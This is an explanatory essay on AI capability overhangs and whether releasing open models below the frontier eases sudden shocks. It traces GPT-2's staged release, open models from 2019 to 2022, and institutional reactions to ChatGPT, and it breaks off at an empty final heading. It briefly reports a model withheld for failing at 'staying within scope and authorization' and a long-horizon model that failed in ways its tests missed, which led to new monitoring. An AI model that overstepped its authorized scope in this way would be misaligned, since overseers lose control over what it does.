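# Capability overhang and the shock of sudden AI discoveries: does open release below the frontier help?

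## What a capability overhang is and why sudden discovery might do harm

A capability overhang is a gap between what existing AI systems can do and what the public and its institutions know about, can access or can use. The term comes up in debates about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who use it usually worry that if capability builds up where few can see it, everyone else may discover it all at once, leaving markets, governments and employers weeks to adjust to changes they could have absorbed over years. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, and DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, both took much of the world by surprise, although both had precursors. One proposed remedy is for developers to publish models somewhat less capable than the best, so that the public can follow the technology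 with a short delay. People use "overhang" for several different gaps, and whether this remedy would help depends a good deal on which one they mean.

### Unreleased, hosted and open models

A trained language model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so the developer's main decision is who gets the file and who gets only the model's answers.

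The most capable models are normally available only inside the companies that built them, and these models make up the unreleased frontier. Outsiders rarely learn their names, but GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception. OpenAI said in late September 2026 that it had held this model back because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A model can also leave the unreleased frontier without ever being released, if publicly available models surpass it. This may already have happened to GPT-6.1, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

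GPT-6.2 Astra belongs to the hosted frontier, the most capable models that the public can use through a company's own service. The company keeps the weights on its own machines and can monitor, limit or end their use. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had released Claude Fable 5.2 on the same terms eight days earlier. It released Claude Mythos 5.2 at the same time, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Mythos is a restricted release, meaning that only selected organisations have access: those that pass a verification programme, and enterprise customers who use it through a security product.

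A developer can also publish the file, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer cannot then take it back. Such a model has open weights, and the best of these models form the open frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at the open frontier at the start of December 2026, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. The standard definition of open source also requires the data recipe, which was missing from all sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Without it, people who download these models cannot rebuild them from scratch.

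Two delays separate the three frontiers. Holding time is how long a finished model stays inside a company before the public can use it. Open lag is how long the open frontier takes to match a level the hosted frontier has reached. Someone who can use only downloadable models waits for both, so if the open lag is three months, that person is more than three months behind the best model in existence.

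### Four gaps with one name

In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked that OpenAI's new GPT-4 had a capability overhang, meaning that nobody knew everything it could do. Neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface", he wrote in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Clark said that people would discover that extent collectively over the following years, and that nobody knew the full range of misuses either.

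Elicitation is the work of finding out what a model can do by prompting it differently, giving it tools or training it further. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) lists ways this work continues after release. Users found that a model solves more problems when they ask it to reason step by step. Customers retrain a model on their own data. Programmers connect it to a calculator or a search engine, or have one model generate and test prompts until something works better. Users also discover flaws late. One found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction, years after OpenAI first deployed it. In these examples the developer isn't hiding anything. It knows about as little as the public, and both learn more when a great many people use the model.

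This gap may have narrowed since 2023. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guessed that it had shrunk or held steady after GPT-4. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks and so brings out many of the capabilities that were easy to reach. The commenter acknowledged that models might still be able to do better than anyone has seen on messy work whose results are hard to check. The argument rests mostly on reasoning rather than measurement, but it is a reason to re-examine claims from 2023 before applying them to the models of 2026.

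Clark had earlier complained about a different problem. He wrote, in a remark that Willison reprints in *4 items tagged “jackclark”*, that the future had arrived but was "locked up in a datacenter", where small groups of people experimented with it. In this case, insiders know roughly what a model can do, but outsiders cannot try it. A company may keep even a model's existence secret, or it may announce the model and publish test scores but refuse access, so the public learns a good deal but can check none of it.

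Other advances can be public for weeks, as a technical paper, a price list or a downloadable model, before investors or ministers notice them. Ethan Mollick, a management scholar who writes about AI at work, described in early 2026 how opinion can then shift overnight. His main example was a report published on 22 February 2026 by Citrini Research, a little-known financial firm. The report presented a fictional scenario in which AI destroys a number of established businesses by 2028, and it contributed to large movements in share prices.

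The remaining gap, the adoption gap, is between what publicly available models can do and what people and organisations use them for. OpenAI now calls this gap a capability overhang. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) estimated it from the number of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many. Of monthly users of the business version of ChatGPT, 19% had never tried its data analysis and 14% had never tried a reasoning model.

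These figures compare users with other users, so they cannot show how far anyone is from the limit of the models, as OpenAI concedes. They also measure effort, and a long computation may be worth nothing to the person who asked for it. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang differently, as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from it. A firm could catch up with heavier users and still get little value from AI.

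Some observers doubt that the adoption gap is real. The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, saw talk of a gap as a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks a product people clearly want. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* pointed out that OpenAI's warning was also advertising, and that AI may not be ready for use everywhere. They have a point, since a model can do well in tests and still be of little help in an office. But companies with something to sell are not the only ones to observe a gap. Mollick, who thinks the models are very capable, found that "remarkably little has changed in most organizations".

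This gap depends more on how fast models improve than on secrecy. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argued that overhangs have formed because models improve so rapidly, and that slower improvement would reduce them. He added that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies commercially, even if their concern about safety is sincere. If he is right about the mechanism, a company that releases each new model the day it is finished makes more capability available but also widens the adoption gap. Asking whether a policy shrinks "the overhang" is therefore not much use without specifying which one.

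The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older term, "hardware overhang", refers to computing power that is already available when somebody finds the software to exploit it. It is a separate subject from capability overhang.

### The argument from sudden discovery

One can set out the worry about hidden capability in three premises:

1. Capability accumulates out of view.
2. Institutions adapt mainly to what they can see.
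3. One large step costs institutions more than several small steps that cover the same distance.

If all three hold, concealment raises the cost of adapting to AI.

The best-known case for the second and third premises is OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it took to mean systems generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one. A gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. They could also work out what they want while the stakes are low. OpenAI would learn from each release, and nobody would face a situation with only "one shot to get it right". The company concluded that it should deploy successively more powerful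 systems.

Deployment could also help malicious actors, disrupt society and the economy, or speed up an unsafe race, and OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted. Its case for continuous deployment gives reasons but no measurements, and the company makes money by deploying models. Neither fact refutes the case, but both are reasons to test it against what happened later.

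OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) restated the policy under the name iterative deployment and now tied it to a view about progress. If AGI is one more point in a series of steadily more useful systems, people can learn from each system how to handle the next, but if AGI comes as a jump, they can only practise for its arrival. OpenAI said it had been cautious with GPT-2, an early model that it at first withheld in 2019, because it believed in a jump. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2.

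By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was using "iterative deployment" in a narrower sense. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that was in limited use inside the company. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI counted this as support for iterative deployment. The episode is decent evidence that a developer learns things from use that it does not learn from tests, but it is not evidence about whether society adapts, because the public could not see the model.

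In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reached the first premise by examining a technical change in how developers use computing power. For years they had improved models mainly by training bigger ones on more text. More recently they had also made gains by letting a model compute for longer on each question, which is known as inference scaling. A company can sell this longer computation to customers or use it internally to train the next model.

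In the internal route, the company lets a model reason at length, which improves its answers, and trains a new model to give those better answers directly. It then repeats the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. After 36 hours it had overtaken the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours it could beat that program by 100 games to nil, and it plateaued after 40 days.

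Ord argued that if language models can improve in the same way, a company could make its best model far more capable without anyone outside knowing. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold for training compute, but Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only once the company deploys the model. Until then, policymakers and the public could not try the model, so it could not change which policies they would consider. Ord therefore expected less regulation, and "a more abrupt shock to the world" when the company deployed the model.

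He acknowledged that the loop might stall early with language models, need ever larger models, or take years of engineering. And if companies spend the extra computation mostly on customers, his analysis points away from an abrupt shock. A model that needs a hundred times the computation per task can do only 1% as many tasks on the day it is ready. The first systems to match human workers might cost more to run than those workers earn, which would give researchers and political leaders a chance to examine them before they change very much. So his prediction of a shock depends on how companies use their computers internally, which is hard for outsiders to observe.

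Ord wanted governments to require companies to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans, whereas OpenAI had emphasized personal experience of the models. This difference matters a lot because if a credible report is enough to convince institutions, a company can prevent the surprise without releasing its model. But if legislators and managers believe only what they have tried, disclosure will leave most of the surprise in place. Ord seems to have held both views, since he blamed the stalled policy debate on people's inability to try the models.

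One large step in capability is more disruptive than several small ones only if disruption grows more than proportionally with the size of the step. Let *d*(*s*) be the disruption caused by a step of size *s*. Four small steps then cause 4*d*(1) and one large step causes *d*(4). If disruption rises with the square of the step, the totals are 4 and 16, so concealing progress until it arrives all at once does much more harm. If disruption is proportional to the step, the totals are equal and concealment adds none. If each change requires a lot of work whatever its size, such as writing new rules and retraining everyone, the single large step is less disruptive. For example, a country that switches the side of the road it drives on does so overnight.

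Which case applies probably varies by field. In computer security, defenders who can repair a few flaws a week may be overwhelmed if a thousand are found at once, so the harm plausibly grows faster than the size of the step. In an office that has to redesign its work for every new model, most of the disruption may be the same however large the step is. Anderljung and colleagues, writing about public safety, named avoiding large jumps between model generations as a possible safety standard, though they called such practices nascent. Small steps also help only if institutions can finish adjusting to one before the next arrives. According to TecAdmin, the three big American developers all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026.

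A discovery about a model's capabilities could cause harm between states before anyone has used the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that advanced AI could produce strategic surprise, and that a government that expects a rival to gain power suddenly may act first, for instance through sabotage or an attack on data centres. The paper's concern is military dominance rather than falling share prices. The danger it describes depends on what a government believes its rival is about to have, so a false belief could also lead it to act.

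### The further claim about open release

Even if the argument holds, it doesn't show that developers can reduce the danger by openly releasing models weaker than the frontier while keeping the strongest systems closed. The idea is that people would download the weaker models, then study and retrain them with fewer restrictions than a hosted service imposes. They would learn roughly what the closed models can do, and institutions would begin to adapt. When a stronger model appeared, they would have less left to adjust to.

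OpenAI's 2023 statement comes close to making this claim. The company wanted to deploy less powerful versions to avoid one-shot situations, and elsewhere it mentioned promoting wider use by offering models through its own service and "open-sourcing them". In its 2025 restatement, the company cautioned that a developer that shares weights should consider how a malicious party could modify the model.

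The claim has several weak points, each of which has to be settled by evidence. The public can already use hosted models that are stronger than the open ones, so an open release has to let people learn things they can't learn from a hosted service. People who try a weak model may also wrongly conclude that AI in general is no better. The release itself might also do harm. Anderljung and colleagues regarded open models as an important public good, but they recommended a delay for potentially dangerous capabilities, much as security researchers keep a flaw quiet until the affected company has had time to fix it. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, during which defenders can prepare. An open release ends this buffer for whatever the released model can do. A restricted release can end it by accident. In 2023 Meta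 gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on application, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

Ord's analysis also matters here because if new capabilities depend on long, costly computation at the time of use, a free model is worth less, since running it is the main expense. Open models would then do less good and less damage than supporters and opponents of open release expect.

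### Questions for each case, and a test

The episodes that people cite for and against all this differ in kind, so it helps to put the same four questions to each.

- **What was already public?** A surprise tells against secrecy only if the surprising thing was in fact secret.
- **How long had the rest been hidden?** This is the holding time, and a model that spent two weeks inside a company can hardly have built up much of an overhang there.
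- **What exactly did people discover?** It may have been a new ability, but it may also have been a low price, an unexpected competitor, a convenient way to use an old ability, or an accident.
- **What did institutions do, and did it last?** A law still in force two years later and a share price that recovered in a month are different sorts of consequence.

A shock here means a large change in the behaviour of markets, governments or other institutions within weeks of a discovery about AI. Shocks need not do harm, as when a legislature quickly passes a sensible law. The claim that shocks overwhelm institutions is much stronger, and it needs a definition precise enough that events could count against it. An institution was overwhelmed if an essential function stopped, if it soon reversed a measure it had taken, or if a backlog of work outlasted the event. Examples would be a stock exchange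 that cannot trade, a ministry that bans a product and lifts the ban a month later, and a team of programmers that still has a queue of unrepaired flaws long after the news coverage ends. A fall in prices does not count, because markets are meant to find new prices. Reversal is the least reliable of these signs, since people also reverse decisions when they have learned something, so one has to look at their reasons.

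The Citrini episode of February 2026 shows how the questions and the test work together. It was a shock because prices moved a great deal within days, but Mollick did not report that any function failed. Readers discovered a story about the future that described no unreleased model. Nobody had hidden anything, so it is hard to see how shorter holding times or more open models would have prevented the shock.

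## Open language models before ChatGPT, 2019 to 2022

For almost four years before ChatGPT appeared, anyone with some technical skill could download open language models, which slowly became more capable. If gradual exposure prepares institutions, there should be some evidence of it from these years. The period is only a rough natural experiment, because nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone without the open models.

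### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a text from its opening, often coherently for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reported that it succeeded about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that it made errors such as describing fires that burn under water. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam, so it withheld the full version and published a much smaller one. It called the decision an experiment and wasn't sure it was right.

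OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, from smallest to largest: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The intervals gave it time to study each model before it published the next. In OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) also hoped that the public would use the delay to become slightly more suspicious of everything it read. OpenAI made the same argument for gradual deployment on a larger scale in 2023.

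Many language researchers were unimpressed. Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract attention. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. When OpenAI released the full version on 5 November, The Next Web ran the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Other developers had released larger models by then, so OpenAI's caution delayed public access to models of this size by rather less than nine months.

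### What OpenAI found in the meantime

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believe news stories written by GPT-2. In an early study, a person picked out the better samples, and 72% of one group of readers found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later study without this selection, 200 people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score out of ten. Solaiman and colleagues report averages of 6.07 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release the largest model.

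All the stories in the later study were generated from the first sentence of one article, about the seizure of a North Korean ship, so the scores may not carry over to other kinds of text. In their written comments, readers often noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none of the 600 said they thought a machine had written it. The survey didn't ask about this directly, but the possibility doesn't seem to have come readily to mind, even eight months after a much-publicised announcement.

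Detectors of machine-written text were fairly accurate, but not accurate enough to rely on. A simple statistical classifier was right 88% of the time for text from the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built by retraining another language model, reached about 95% on the largest. OpenAI considered this too low for a detector working alone, and in August it had suggested that a deployed system would need at least 99.9%. If a school used a detector that misjudged 5% of human writing, it would accuse 50 of every 1,000 honest pupils. GLTR, a tool that highlights how predictable each word is to a language model, raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%.

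OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing spam and phishing, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by May. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that the danger was real by retraining GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist ideologies and obtaining fairly consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI admitted it could not see what states or skilled criminals were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

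The lack of visible misuse has at least two possible explanations. Staged release may have given defenders time, or GPT-2 may not have been worth misusing, since producing convincing messages consistently still took a good deal of human supervision. The episode is therefore weak evidence that staging prevented harm. Jack Clark, who had worked on the release at OpenAI, looked back on it in 2024 in a passage that Willison reproduces. He wrote that forecasters of AI risks have "a poor record" of judging the timing, scale and severity of harms.

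### GPT-3 behind a service, weaker models in the open

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI did not publish the weights and, as InfoQ (2021) reported, let developers use the model only through a hosted service.

EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, set out to fill the gap. It released GPT-Neo, in sizes of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on 22 March 2021, according to VentureBeat. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed on 9 June (noze, *GPT-NeoX and GPT-J*). GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, became downloadable on 9 February 2022, as EleutherAI (2022) had announced a week earlier. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo under the MIT licence and the other two models under Apache 2.0. Both licences permit almost any use, including commercial use.

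Two much larger models arrived in 2022. Meta published OPT in May (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but Meta gave the largest, with 175 billion, only to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, followed in July. More than 1,200 people registered for the project, and a French public grant supplied the computing time (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). BLOOM was open to everyone, under a "responsible AI" licence that prohibits certain harmful uses.

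*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) shows how far two of EleutherAI's models were behind GPT-3 on the same tests, when none of them was given worked examples first. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX-20B | Largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (choose the sensible continuation) | 51.8 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
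| ARC Challenge (harder school science questions) | 34.0 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 25.9 | 40.9 |

GPT-NeoX-20B scored only about three points below GPT-3 in completing passages but fifteen below it in general knowledge. The two open models did better than GPT-3 in arithmetic, probably because their training data contained a lot of mathematics. Someone who tried GPT-NeoX-20B would therefore have judged GPT-3's fluency fairly accurately but underestimated its general knowledge.

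The largest OPT model came closer to GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues found that it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and fell behind on three, with no clear result on the others. Open models had therefore taken about two years to catch up with the 2020 version of GPT-3, and in May 2022 only approved researchers could get the largest OPT model. Two months later, more than four months before ChatGPT, anyone could download BLOOM, a model of about the same size. Le Scao and colleagues judged it competitive on a wide range of tests.

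### Who learned from the open models

Researchers clearly benefited from open models. The staged release of GPT-2 gave them a detector and a large collection of sample outputs for building more detectors. Black and colleagues list other work that earlier open models made possible, including studies of how much training text a model memorises and can leak.

Researchers found that GPT-J does better on a sum the more often that sum occurs in its training data, which suggests that the model partly recalls answers instead of calculating them. They could count how often each sum occurred because EleutherAI had published the data. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for GPT-3, since access through a hosted service did not include the training data. Open models also let researchers test a general claim about language models. An earlier study had reported that worked examples do not help a model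 on a well-known test of academic knowledge, but it had tested only GPT-3, and several open models did improve.

There is much less evidence about other institutions. OpenAI testified in the US Congress in June 2019 about synthetic media, including text. When it announced GPT-2, it had also urged governments to monitor the spread of AI systematically and measure how capabilities were progressing. Clark still stood by that recommendation in 2024, so he presumably did not think governments had fully adopted it. The French state helped pay for BLOOM, but that does not show that it prepared for the model's effects.

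EU legislators noticed general-purpose AI before ChatGPT. The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, from April 2021, classified systems by their intended purpose and had no separate rules for systems that could serve many purposes. In November 2021 the Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate, circulated a draft that mentioned such systems mainly to exempt them, so that putting one on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act. The Council changed its approach during 2022, and the position it adopted on 6 December extended some duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, leaving the details to later rules.

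ChatGPT had launched six days earlier, but negotiators had prepared the text before then. This is probably the clearest case of an institution getting ready in advance. The open language models probably had little to do with it, though, because the Council's definition of general-purpose AI covered image recognition and translation as well as answering questions.

Schools, exam boards and publishers were less involved in the discussion. OpenAI's four research partners for GPT-2 were three universities and a university-level institute, and they studied disinformation, extremism, bias and detection. Solaiman and colleagues mention the education system in an aside, as a place where people might need to track information such as how long somebody took to write a text. This anticipated the problem teachers had at the end of 2022 fairly well. But few teachers read technical reports from AI companies,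 and some school systems reacted so hastily to the launch of ChatGPT that they seem to have had no policy ready. Individual teachers may well have experimented with language models earlier, without their schools changing anything.

### Too weak, or too hard to use

Supporters of gradual exposure could argue that it never really happened, because the open models were too poor, or too awkward to run, to teach the general public anything. If so, the lack of preparation in 2022 is weak evidence about what better open models would have achieved.

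*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible, which also depends on computing power, cost and a convenient interface. By that standard, the open models of 2022 were barely accessible. GPT-NeoX-20B ran most economically on two high-end gaming graphics cards or one professional card. BLOOM's weights alone take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An exam board that wanted to test BLOOM on last year's questions would have needed a server or someone else to run the model for it.

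But some weaker models were easy to try. From May 2019, a website called Talk to Transformer let anyone type a sentence into a browser and see GPT-2 continue it. VentureBeat reported that GPT-J was free to use on EleutherAI's website. A head teacher could have tested it in a few minutes in 2021 without installing anything, so inconvenience can't be the whole explanation.

The head teacher would have seen a model that continued text and often drifted off topic. It answered 17% of general knowledge questions correctly when given no examples. The head teacher could reasonably have concluded that pupils could not yet hand in its essays. The useful lesson was how quickly the models were improving, but learning that from experience meant trying GPT-2, trying GPT-J two years later, and then extrapolating. Researchers do this as part of their job, but a school has little reason to return to a tool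 that was useless the first time. People may therefore learn less from small steps than OpenAI hoped, because each step is easy to dismiss.

GPT-3 was stronger than EleutherAI's models and available from 2020, at first to people who had applied for access, yet it did not lead most institutions to prepare either. This may be because it was a service for programmers, which would again make inconvenience the main obstacle. In that case, a strong open model with a simple interface might have prepared them. Another possibility is that institutions seldom prepare for a technology until their pupils, customers or voters are using it. Publishing weights would then have made little difference until somebody turned them into a popular product.

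## The launch of ChatGPT, November 2022

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free public website. Within weeks programmers, teachers and Google's managers were changing their plans because of it. Neither GPT-3 nor the open models had had this effect. ChatGPT was disruptive even though it revealed little hidden capability. OpenAI did have a stronger model at the time, but the public could not see it.

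### What OpenAI added to GPT-3.5

ChatGPT was a retrained version of a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). Developers could already pay to use closely related models. Jan Leike, one of the people responsible for ChatGPT, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that the same basic models had been available to developers "for almost a year". OpenAI released another GPT-3.5 model, davinci-003, in the same week as ChatGPT (VentureBeat, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*).

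The main technical addition was training on dialogue. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. It mixed in examples from InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions, after converting them into dialogues. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Over several rounds, it adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI had already used this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, for InstructGPT.

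The conversational data seems to have mattered a lot. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, told Heaven that it had "a big positive impact". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw capability, but that ChatGPT more readily infers what users want and lets them get there by going back and forth. The two statements are compatible because most benchmarks score one answer to a carefully worded question, so they don't measure the benefit of being able to ask again. OpenAI had seen something similar with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, far larger GPT-3.

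The other addition was the website. Before that, people who wanted to use GPT-3.5 had to open a developer account, pay by the amount of text once their trial credit ran out, and know how to word a request. The barrier wasn't very high, since OpenAI had dropped its waiting list in November 2021 and a developer account included the Playground, a page where users could type text and see how a model continued it. But few people outside the field had any reason to look for it. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) cites company documents that projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 from all of OpenAI's products. The market for models that scored about as well as ChatGPT was evidently small as long as only developers knew about them.

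### What OpenAI's staff expected

According to Kahn, OpenAI nearly dropped the project. A team started on a chatbot in early 2022, mainly to improve the company's language models. The first testers did not like it because they didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, found that it lacked the right data, and returned to the general one. Greg Brockman, the company's president, admitted that he had not known whether it would work.

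The doubts lasted until the night before the launch. On OpenAI's podcast (OpenAI, 2025), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, remembered thinking on the first day that the usage dashboard must be broken, and on the third that the excitement would certainly die off. The podcast's host recalled that Sam Altman, the chief executive, predicted the same at the staff Christmas party several weeks later.

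A forecast from before the launch is better evidence than these recollections, because people may enjoy remembering how little they expected a great success. There is one, though it rests on the word of a single employee. In a press account that Willison (2023) reproduces, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced a million users within five days. Many employees who had no direct part in the launch, including some who worked on safety, did not notice that it had happened. OpenAI's preparations also suggest that it expected fewer users. Turley said the company ran out of graphics processors and database connections, and the site was down all the time in the beginning.

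People who had worked with the model for months underestimated the response at least tenfold. Chen attributed this to how quickly anyone who builds these models gets used to their abilities and can no longer imagine encountering them for the first time. This is a problem for Ord's later proposal that companies disclose their capabilities to prevent a shock. If OpenAI had disclosed everything it knew about ChatGPT in October 2022, regulators would have read about a more convenient version of a product already on sale. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the team had not thought of the model as "a completely new risk".

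### How quickly people came

Brockman's million is a company figure, but the better-known figures for the following months are outside estimates, most of them from the bank UBS. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) reports 57 million users by the end of December and probably 100 million monthly users by the end of January. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram took two and a half years. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported that UBS relied on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, and that about 13 million people a day visited ChatGPT's site in January.

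Estimates of ChatGPT's early user numbers are rough. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) cites a UBS figure of 123 million monthly users, while Forbes' *The AI Era Begins Right Now*, from early 2023, puts the total at only "5 million-plus". The figures may differ partly because they count different things. Traffic data can count one person twice if they use a phone and a laptop, and it gives a one-time visitor the same weight as a daily user.

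There is stronger evidence that people kept using ChatGPT. Altman announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and The Information (2026) reported in July 2026, citing figures OpenAI had shared internally, that the number was close to one billion. OpenAI had hoped to reach that level seven months earlier.

### How institutions reacted

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the launch. Its moderators explained that the answers were wrong too often but looked plausible, and that people were posting thousands of them without checking them. The volunteers who review answers on the site could not keep up. The moderators called the ban temporary, but the site kept it and extended it to other text generators. In mid-2023 the company behind the site, fearing false accusations, told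 moderators to stop deleting posts merely because they appeared machine-written, and many moderators went on strike for two months. OpenAI had also had trouble reliably detecting machine-written text with GPT-2 in 2019.

Google's managers declared a "code red", *The New York Times* reported on 21 December. Google already had its own chatbot model, LaMDA, which it had announced in May 2021 but had let outsiders try only in limited demonstrations. CNBC reported that executives told staff in December that Google had more of a reputation to lose than a start-up. By February Google was fast-tracking LaMDA's release, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from*. It presented its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market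 value on 8 February. Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. LaMDA is a better example than ChatGPT of capability that a company kept from the public, and ChatGPT prompted Google to release it.

New York City's education department, which runs the largest school district in the United States, confirmed in the first week of January that it had blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices, citing its effect on learning and the safety and accuracy of its answers. Schools could apply for access to teach about AI, and pupils could still use ChatGPT at home. On 18 May David Banks, the head of the school system, lifted the block in an article for the education news site Chalkbeat. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had led the department to overlook what the technology could do for pupils and teachers. The department had spoken to technology companies and teachers in the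 meantime and may have learned something from them, but Banks's description of the original decision makes this the clearest case from the period of a hasty decision being reversed.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The Garante objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. A data leak on 20 March had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. In April the Garante listed its conditions for OpenAI to resume, and the service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had publicly explained which personal data it used for training and given Europeans a form to object to this use. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were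 at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. The Garante still wanted a proper age verification system.

Unlike New York, Italy got something in return for lifting its measure, so the reversal is not a sign of panic. The Garante objected to OpenAI training models on personal data from the web, which the company had been doing for years. OpenAI had also been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, but the regulator acted only once millions of people were using ChatGPT.

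The European Union took much longer to react. The member states' draft of the AI Act already covered general-purpose AI, but left the details for later. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament went further with a version that set duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others can adapt to many uses. These developers would have to assess and reduce risks, and those who made text and image generators would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

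France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules in November 2023 and proposed codes of conduct instead. On 8 December the negotiators agreed on binding rules anyway, with documentation and copyright duties for all general-purpose models and extra duties for the most powerful. These duties have applied since August 2025. ChatGPT probably did not put the subject on the agenda, but it turned a clause that left the details for later into a separate part of the law. The process does not look much like a panic, since it took a year and opponents had time to organise and partly succeed.

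### Measured effects

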